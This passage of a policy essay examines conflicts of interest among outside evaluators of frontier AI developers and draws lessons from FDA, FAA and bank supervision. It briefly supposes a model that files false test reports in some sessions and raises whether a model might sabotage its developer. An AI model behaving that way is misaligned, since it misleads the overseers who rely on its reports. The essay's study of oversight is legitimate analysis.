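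Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and the companies would sell a joint product to help clients adopt Claude for writing software. Accenture therefore profits when companies buy Claude, and a report that put customers off Claude would hurt Accenture's sales. This conflict of interest would remain even if a government paid for the evaluation.

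Accenture has some protection against pressure from Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, so it does not depend on one developer. It also has a reputation to protect with clients, who would be angry to learn that it had overlooked a dangerous fault. But a firm that sells both developers' products has little reason to judge either developer harshly. And although Accenture could easily survive losing Anthropic's business, the managers responsible for it might lose their jobs.

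Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet this standard on paper because of its size, but the standard does not address whether the evaluator earns money by selling the product it is evaluating.

### The evaluators' open letter

On the day of the Accenture announcement, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers published an open letter about embedded evaluators. As quoted by The Straits Times, it says these evaluators should not belong to the leading AI companies, be governed by them, or have "other significant commercial business with them". Tom's Guide pointed out that Anthropic's joint business with Accenture deserved attention for this reason. "Significant" is open to interpretation, but it would be hard to argue that the term excludes a dedicated business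 group with tens of thousands of trained staff.

The letter also rules out any payment or reward that is "contingent on the evaluator's findings", but it does not forbid fixed fees. Larch's auditor received a fixed fee and still stood to lose $1 million by writing a harsh report. The chance of another contract is a reward that depends on the findings, even if no contract mentions it. A strict reading of the letter would therefore bar developers from choosing their own evaluators, which its signatories may not have intended.

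An accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat should be acceptable under this rule, because it rewards an evaluator for matching an independent check, whether the finding is good or bad for the developer.

### Non-profits with their own money

METR avoids the problem of fees by relying on donations, and it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Donors committed roughly $71 million in 2026, which made it well funded by the standards of the field. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* names the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts among its funders, along with organisations connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good.

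David Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some people at METR used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Former colleagues may find it harder to accuse each other of carelessness, though few people learn to evaluate these companies' models without working on them. A donor with a stake in Anthropic could also prefer a favorable report. But METR has publicly called Anthropic's arguments inadequate more than once, so these ties have not prevented public criticism, whatever other influence they have.

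METR does depend on developers for access to their models and for free *tokens*, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. Scripps News reports that METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If Larch stopped supplying them, METR could use its donations to pay for the public models, but it could not buy access to an unreleased one. Losing that access would also make its work less interesting to donors. The threat of replacement is therefore weaker for METR than for a commercial auditor, but it still exists.

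### OpenAI's choices

OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for different tasks. In a blog post quoted by ITPro, it in effect explained why it wanted several evaluators, describing an assessment "ecosystem" with "diverse expertise and approaches". That is sensible because a group that studies the inner workings of models may miss what a group that reads training records would find. Using several evaluators also means that no single one sees everything, and that OpenAI can give more work to whichever one it finds easiest to deal with.

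OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally makes people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it has audited. Such rules deal with individuals who hope for a job at the developer, but an organisation that hopes to be invited back has a similar motive to please the developer. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI approves the members of a team. Where it does, an evaluator also has reason to propose people OpenAI will like.

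### How these arrangements compare with Gujarat

The table sets the arrangements with Accenture and METR beside the two systems in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Independent repeat checks | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Very little oversight | None |
| Gujarat, new rules | A random draw | A central pool | 20 per cent of readings | A bonus in the second year |
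| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | None announced | None announced |
| METR at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer, if METR agrees | METR's donors | None announced | None announced |

Accenture's position is closest to that of an auditor under Gujarat's old rules. METR's is better because the developer does not pay it, but the developer still chooses it. The comparison is a little unfair to both, because plants in Gujarat needed a report only to satisfy the law, so a worthless one would do. Anthropic wants the public and its customers to believe the report, so it has a reason to pick an evaluator that people trust. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable without oversight.

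A central pool need not cost developers more than they already plan to spend. Anthropic's $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year, although not all of that will be fees. If Anthropic paid the fees to an independent body that then hired Accenture or METR, the evaluator would no longer lose income by displeasing Anthropic. Someone would have to run the pool, and developers would have to trust it with a lot of money.

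Random assignment would be harder to arrange in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned against leaving oversight to so few, The Straits Times reports. A developer also has good reason to refuse an unknown evaluator that might pass its secrets to a rival. As a compromise, an outside body could choose each developer's evaluator at random from a list of those that had met agreed security standards.

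The evaluator would also need time to learn how the developer works. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complicated fields should keep an assignment for longer than a year. An AI evaluator could stay for two years, say, provided the developer could not shorten or renew the term.

### Licences and registers

Some American lawmakers want the government to decide who may act as an evaluator. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed in 2025 that governments license *independent verification organisations* to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could depend on the developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". The FRONTIER Act contains a version of this proposal that Fathom helped to draft.

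California went further in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. One sets up a state framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic had backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using verification organisations.

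Licensing helps keep out incompetent evaluators, and a register lets the public see who is doing the work. But Gujarat also certified auditors under its old rules and threatened to strike off dishonest ones, and nearly a third of their readings were still false. The threat had little effect because hardly anyone checked the reports. The success of licensing in California will therefore depend largely on whether the state rechecks some of the evaluators' work and whether developers can still shop around among licensed evaluators.

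### Rechecking a judgement about AI risk

The colleges in Gujarat rechecked auditors' work simply by putting the same kind of instrument in the same chimney and comparing the two numbers. Pollution varies from day to day, but an auditor who invented results would show up clearly over many readings.

Evaluators' findings about AI can sometimes be checked in a similar way. Larch's evaluator found false test reports in 40 of 2,000 sessions, or 2 per cent. If it drew those sessions at random, a second evaluator that drew its own random sample of 2,000 should find a rate between about 1.1 and 2.9 per cent, 95 times out of 100. A rate of 6 per cent would strongly suggest a problem with one evaluator's work, or with the records Larch had given it. An outside body could pay evaluators an accuracy bonus based on such comparisons.

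It could not do the same for the most important conclusion, how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 for each release and another puts it at 1 in 100. The chance that Larch makes ten releases without a catastrophe is 99 per cent under the first estimate and about 90 per cent under the second. That outcome would barely favour one estimate over the other, even though they differ tenfold, so a lenient evaluator could keep collecting its bonus for years.

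Asking a second team to judge the same evidence would help, but experts can disagree in good faith. According to Scripps News, members of METR's team disagreed about some of their findings on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, although they had the same data. So if two evaluators disagree about a risk, that is much weaker evidence of bias than if two pollution readings differ. The developer would also have to give both teams access to its systems, and the model might have changed before the second team arrived.

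Another way to check an evaluator is to give it a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports the change. A government testing body could train a model with a hidden fault, mix it in with ordinary ones and see which evaluators find it. This would expose evaluators who are careless or avoid bad news. It would reveal less about how well they find faults nobody has thought to plant. An evaluator that guessed which model was the test could also be thorough with that one and lenient with the rest.

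## What drug, aircraft and bank regulation show over decades

AI developers and outside evaluators have worked together for only a few years, too short a time to tell whether their arrangements will last. American drug companies, aircraft makers and banks have argued with their regulators for most of a century. Those regulators have legal powers that METR and Apollo lack but have still made serious mistakes, which researchers and congressional investigators have studied in detail.

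### Drug approval

From 1938, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to send evidence of its safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could sell it. In September 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She thought the safety evidence was weak and kept asking for more, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. By late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects.

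Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as showing that it was safe. Companies also had to wait for the FDA's approval, so an unanswered application now kept a drug off the market. The American early-access arrangement for AI models gives officials less power than even the 1938 law gave Kelsey, because a developer can release its model after the 30 days whether or not officials object.

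The company still makes many of the decisions. It chooses which drugs to develop, pays for the trials and sets the price. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, explains that the FDA judges drugs' benefits and risks from full reports of the clinical studies and does not develop or test drugs itself. The FDA decides whether a drug can go on sale and what its label must tell doctors.

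*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an opinion article, cites a 1973 study in which the economist Sam Peltzman found that the 1962 law greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety, and left consumers worse off. But when the FDA later applied the law's new standard to drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, it found that roughly 1,050 of about 3,400 products did not work. Peltzman's objection is strongest for people with a fatal illness and no good treatment, who lose little by trying a drug that fails. It is also easy to overlook, because doctors can identify a patient injured by a bad drug but can rarely identify one who died waiting for a good drug.

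When the FDA refuses an application, it sends the company a *complete response letter* that lists all its reasons. The company can fix the problems and apply again, ask for a hearing or give up. A table reprinted by the trade publication Pink Sheet (2015) covers 61 applications that the FDA initially refused between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had approved 25 of them, or 41 per cent, by the time of the study. Refusal is therefore routine, and both sides know how to handle it. Anthropic and the Commerce Department had no such procedure in June and had to invent one during a crisis.

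The FDA can also ask a committee of outside experts for advice. It had done so for 35 of the 61 applications, and it refused 18 of those despite the committee's support. According to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, the agency usually follows its committees' advice, and when it doesn't, it is usually more cautious than they were.

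For decades the FDA kept its refusal letters secret, so the public mostly heard about refusals from the companies. FDA researchers compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*). Companies issued no press release after 18 per cent of the letters, and in another 21 per cent of cases the press release matched nothing in the letter (BioCentury, 2015, *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters*). The public therefore learned none of the FDA's reasons in about two out of five cases.

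Overall, the press releases matched 14 per cent of the statements in the letters, according to The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason* (2015). That figure may be a little unfair, because it counts a minor manufacturing complaint the same as a major safety one. But Peter Lurie, who led the study, told The Rheumatologist that the press releases left out most findings that linked a drug to a higher death rate.

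Lurie suggested that the FDA could publish the letters itself, though this would probably require new regulations, according to RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*. Ten years later, in July 2025, the agency published more than 200 old letters, and in September it promised to publish new ones promptly. An AI regulator that could block model releases would not automatically be as open as METR.

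### Fees and deadlines at the FDA

By the late 1980s, drug companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, complained that the FDA took too long to review drugs. Under a law passed in 1992, companies began to pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the FDA promised faster decisions in return. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or six months for drugs it considered a priority. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

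A drug company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves its drug or refuses it, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient agency. The fees therefore create less of a conflict of interest than a developer's payments to an auditor it has chosen. But the law authorising the fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates new targets with the industry before each renewal. Because the FDA depends on this money, it has a strong reason to meet its deadlines even though, as KFF Health News noted, no law requires it to.

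In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether deadline pressure affected the quality of decisions. Among drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14 per cent were later withdrawn by companies for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs.

The FDA challenged the study, pointing out errors in its data. Daniel Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a handful of missing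 warnings could change the result noticeably. Still, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size.

Difficult drugs might take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the comparison group included drugs that missed their deadlines, and some of those were presumably among the hardest cases.

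Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, with more data and more measures of safety. They found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Their evidence from advisory committees suggests that reviewers ran short of time for the final steps, such as agreeing on warnings and planning how to manage known risks. They explain that an agency might accept this because a missed deadline is obvious at once, while the harm from a hasty approval is uncertain and may take years to appear.

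Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines may do more good than harm, since patients benefit from getting drugs sooner. The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, but an AI evaluator that runs out of time cannot refuse a model, so the same kind of deadline would do more damage to its work.

The fees have not protected the FDA from politics. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* reports that the government cut about 3,500 FDA posts in April 2025, affecting more than one in six employees. The agency kept its legal powers but had fewer people to use them. The division that answered doctors' and patients' questions about drug safety lost at least three quarters of its staff.

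### How Boeing's employees came to check Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of an airliner before airlines can fly it, and each aircraft then needs its own certificate. For decades the agency has let some of the manufacturers' employees carry out checks on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to do everything and the people who designed an aircraft usually understand it best. In 2005 it expanded this system by letting manufacturers run whole units of such employees. At Boeing they are called authorised representatives. They judge for the FAA whether Boeing's designs meet the agency's rules, but Boeing pays them and decides on their promotions.

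Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames Boeing's design and management and the FAA's weak oversight. Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor and had not told pilots it existed. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation, a delay he considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds.

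In 2016, one of the authorised representatives asked Boeing what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received bad sensor data, the two problems behind the crashes. Boeing did not investigate properly, and the representative did not tell the FAA. According to an earlier email, a representative agreed to Boeing's plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny.

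Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, while it was certifying the MAX. Of those who responded, 39 per cent believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four fifths of that group recalled more than one occasion. Asked about the survey at a congressional hearing, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97 per cent of employees understood how to report pressure. Many of them may still have decided that it was safer not to report it.

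In a draft survey from 2020, 56 per cent of employees in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought outsiders had too much influence on the agency, and 54 per cent thought it delegated work inappropriately. Several officials told the committee that managers had overruled the FAA's technical experts at Boeing's request. The committee calls this *regulatory capture*, though employees' opinions alone cannot establish that managers were serving Boeing.

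Democratic staff wrote the House report, and an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had been less critical in January 2020, concluding that the certification system was effective and that delegation was a sound part of it. Delegation also does not fully explain the failure, because an FAA engineer given Boeing's misleading description of MCAS might have missed the danger too. But a representative on the FAA's payroll would have risked less by reporting his doubts.

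The FAA's penalties had been too small to matter much. In 2015 it settled 13 investigations of Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if the company broke the agreement. Boeing had made over $80 billion in gross profit during about the same period as most of the violations. The House committee cites a Washington Post report that Boeing later failed to meet some of its obligations and that the FAA had not demanded the extra money. Short of grounding the whole fleet, the top of its enforcement pyramid, the agency had few measures that Boeing would notice.

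### What the FAA took back and what it returned

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. In November 2019 the FAA began issuing the final certificate for each new MAX itself, a job Boeing's representatives had done, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. A law passed in December 2020 gave the agency a say over who could become a representative and made it illegal for managers to interfere with the representatives' work. It also required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command.

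In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had not put back four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 of the aircraft a month. The agency had lacked this kind of intermediate penalty, which cost Boeing money every month but let airlines keep flying the aircraft they already had.

The FAA then began to loosen its restrictions. It renewed Boeing's right to use representatives for three years from June 2025. In late September it let them issue certificates for some aircraft again, alternating weeks with its own inspectors. In October it raised the production limit to 42 aircraft a month. Alternating weeks was a sensible way to start because the FAA could compare aircraft that Boeing had cleared with aircraft it had inspected itself.

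The timing was harder to defend, because about two weeks before returning the certificates, the agency had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations. In one of them, a Boeing employee pressed a representative to approve an aircraft the representative thought was below standard, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. This happened in the months around the blowout, and Boeing may have improved since, but its representatives had reported the same kind of pressure in 2016.

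### Examiners inside the banks

The closest precedent for embedded evaluators comes from banking. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of America's central bank, has long stationed teams of examiners inside the largest Wall Street banks, where they can demand almost any record. The Federal Reserve can order a bank to change its practices, stop it from buying other companies, fine it or remove its managers, but the bank decides whom to lend to and which deals to make. Most disputes take place in private, through letters that list problems the bank must fix and that the bank generally cannot publish.

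After the 2008 financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why the New York Fed's supervisors had not done more. Beim's 2009 report described employees who deferred to the banks, avoided arguments and feared contradicting their superiors. Some thought they would get more information by staying friendly with the banks. One person told Beim they saw "the capture set in" after three weeks on the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to do so. The report was not public until the commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011.

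In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs as a legal compliance specialist. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in May 2012 after she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in September 2014.

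Some of the recordings concern a deal in which Goldman helped a Spanish bank, Santander, look better capitalised. The senior Fed official at Goldman privately called the deal legal but shady. He planned to challenge Goldman about it, but was much gentler in the meeting than he had planned. Afterwards, a colleague worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future. METR and Redwood had a similar worry when they wrote their Hugging Face report. The Fed's legal right of access did not remove the worry, because its examiners still depended on Goldman to tell them which of its thousands of deals deserved attention.

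The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its integrity and said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance. Goldman said it did have a policy on conflicts of interest. Dudley told a Senate hearing in November 2014 that a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer, meaning that supervisors should mainly prevent disasters, not look for offenders. The courts rejected Segarra's lawsuit without deciding why the Fed had dismissed her. They held that the whistleblower law covered only reports of broken laws or regulations, and that she had relied instead on a Federal Reserve advisory letter.

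The recordings are therefore better evidence about the culture than about the dismissal. Listeners heard a small part of what Segarra recorded, from one team at one bank. But the excerpts closely match what Beim found three years earlier by interviewing other people, which makes it less likely that Segarra's team was unusual.

Examiners also go to work for banks they know. In 2014 Goldman hired Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner, who then obtained confidential Fed documents from a friend still working there. Goldman dismissed him and later paid $50 million to New York's bank regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. American law makes senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they have examined, which delays the reward for being agreeable but does not remove it.

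Smaller banks provide better evidence, because federal and state examiners take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones. The paper found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the leniency. State examiners seemed to worry more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources. So examiners can be too lenient without standing to gain personally, and a conflict-of-interest rule would not catch this.

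Regulators also have to get companies to fix the problems they find. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had been too slow to make it fix them.

### How the three systems compare

| | Drugs | Aircraft | Banks |
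|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A company cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it | An airline cannot fly an aircraft until the FAA certifies it | A bank acts first, and the supervisor can then order changes |
| Expertise | Company runs the trials; FDA staff and outside experts judge them | Mostly at the manufacturer | Bank staff know the deals better than examiners do |
| Staff movement | Many reviewers later work for drug companies | Representatives already work for the manufacturer | Examiners move to banks, after a year's wait if they are senior |
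| Deadlines | Ten months, or six for priority drugs | The manufacturer's delivery schedule creates the pressure | None for most supervision |
| Delegation | Testing, but not the final judgement | Many judgements about compliance | Little |

The FDA looks strongest on most of these measures, though its staff also move to the industry. Bien and Prasad (2016) followed 26 cancer and blood specialists who had left the agency's review staff and found that 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. Colleagues and outside experts can still check a lenient FDA reviewer's conclusions against trial data, whereas an examiner at Goldman could be lenient without anyone outside the room knowing, just by not asking a follow-up question.

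Legal power helped in all three industries, but it did not make officials willing to use it. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, and the Federal Reserve could have acted sooner against Silicon Valley Bank. The FDA has an advantage because it has to decide on every application, so a strict reviewer only has to withhold approval, whereas a strict bank examiner has to confront the bank. If legislators ever give someone the power to block AI models, whether models are blocked until approved or allowed until someone intervenes may matter as much as the size of the penalties.

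### What carries over to AI

Time is the main obstacle to copying the FDA. If a drug sells under patent for 12 years, a ten-month review equals about 7 per cent of that time. Larch sells a model for four months, and 7 per cent of that is about eight days. Nobody could run the equivalent of a clinical trial in eight days, so a regulator that needed more time would have to start while Larch was still training the model. The FDA already does something similar when it meets companies before their main trials to discuss what evidence it will want. Larch and its regulator could likewise agree, before either side knows the results, on which tests the model must pass.

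For this to work, both sides must accept the tests. Drug companies and the FDA disagree about particular trials, but they mostly agree that a large randomised trial is a good way to test whether a drug works. AI has no comparably accepted test for whether a model would sabotage its developer. An evaluator's judgement on such a question looks more like a bank examiner's than an FDA reviewer's. This is worrying because bank examiners found such judgements the hardest to defend against a confident bank.

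AI models also change more easily than drugs do. A pill on sale has the same formula as the pill tested in the trial, but Larch can alter its model on a Friday and release it on Monday. Aircraft are closer to AI. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a design that the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing had strong reasons to present its new features as small changes to familiar ones. An AI developer facing a strict review of new models would likewise have reason to call its next model an update. A regulator would need a rule for deciding when several small changes add up to a new model, and should expect developers to argue over every case.

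The small number of developers makes AI resemble aircraft more than drugs. The FDA can refuse one company's drug without much effect on the rest of the industry. The FAA was overseeing Boeing, the only large American maker of airliners, and airlines, factory workers and foreign buyers all depended on its deliveries. Officials who consider Anthropic or OpenAI essential to competition with China will feel similar pressure. Foreign regulators helped in 2019 because they could ground the 737 MAX without first persuading Washington. The European Commission might do the same for AI if it has its own access to the models and does not rely on American tests.

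Boeing's representatives show the risk of relying on a developer's own safety staff. They understood the aircraft, and at least one asked the right questions, but his concerns stayed within the company. The White House accord relies partly on such internal teams, which would be more useful if their members could take a concern to an outside evaluator without asking a manager. OpenAI's terms with Apollo make that difficult for anyone not on the approved list.

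The FAA's production limit may be the easiest measure to copy. A regulator worried about a model already on sale could stop the developer from adding new customers, or restrict the riskiest features to companies the regulator has checked, while existing users kept access to the other features. The Commerce Department did something like this when it restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5, but only after the June ban. Limiting access to an AI model is a less reliable safeguard than reducing the number of aircraft that could crash, because one dangerous user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

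Experience with bank regulation suggests rotating embedded evaluators and getting a second opinion on their work. METR's six people at Anthropic will eat lunch with its engineers, learn its vocabulary and come to understand why its choices seem reasonable to the people making them. They need this familiarity to do the job well, but roughly the same thing happened to the examiners in Beim's report. METR colleagues who had never worked at Anthropic could challenge them, though the barrier that protects Anthropic's secrets makes this harder. A different evaluator could also examine every other model, much as state and federal examiners alternate at small banks. If one evaluator were consistently more lenient, people would at least have reason to ask why.

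Rotation would be difficult with so few qualified evaluators, and each new team would spend weeks getting oriented. Replacing two of the six members every few months would be less disruptive. The evaluator could also keep a written record of disagreements within the team, including findings that one member wanted to report and the others did not. The public learned of such a disagreement at the New York Fed only because Segarra had recorded meetings.
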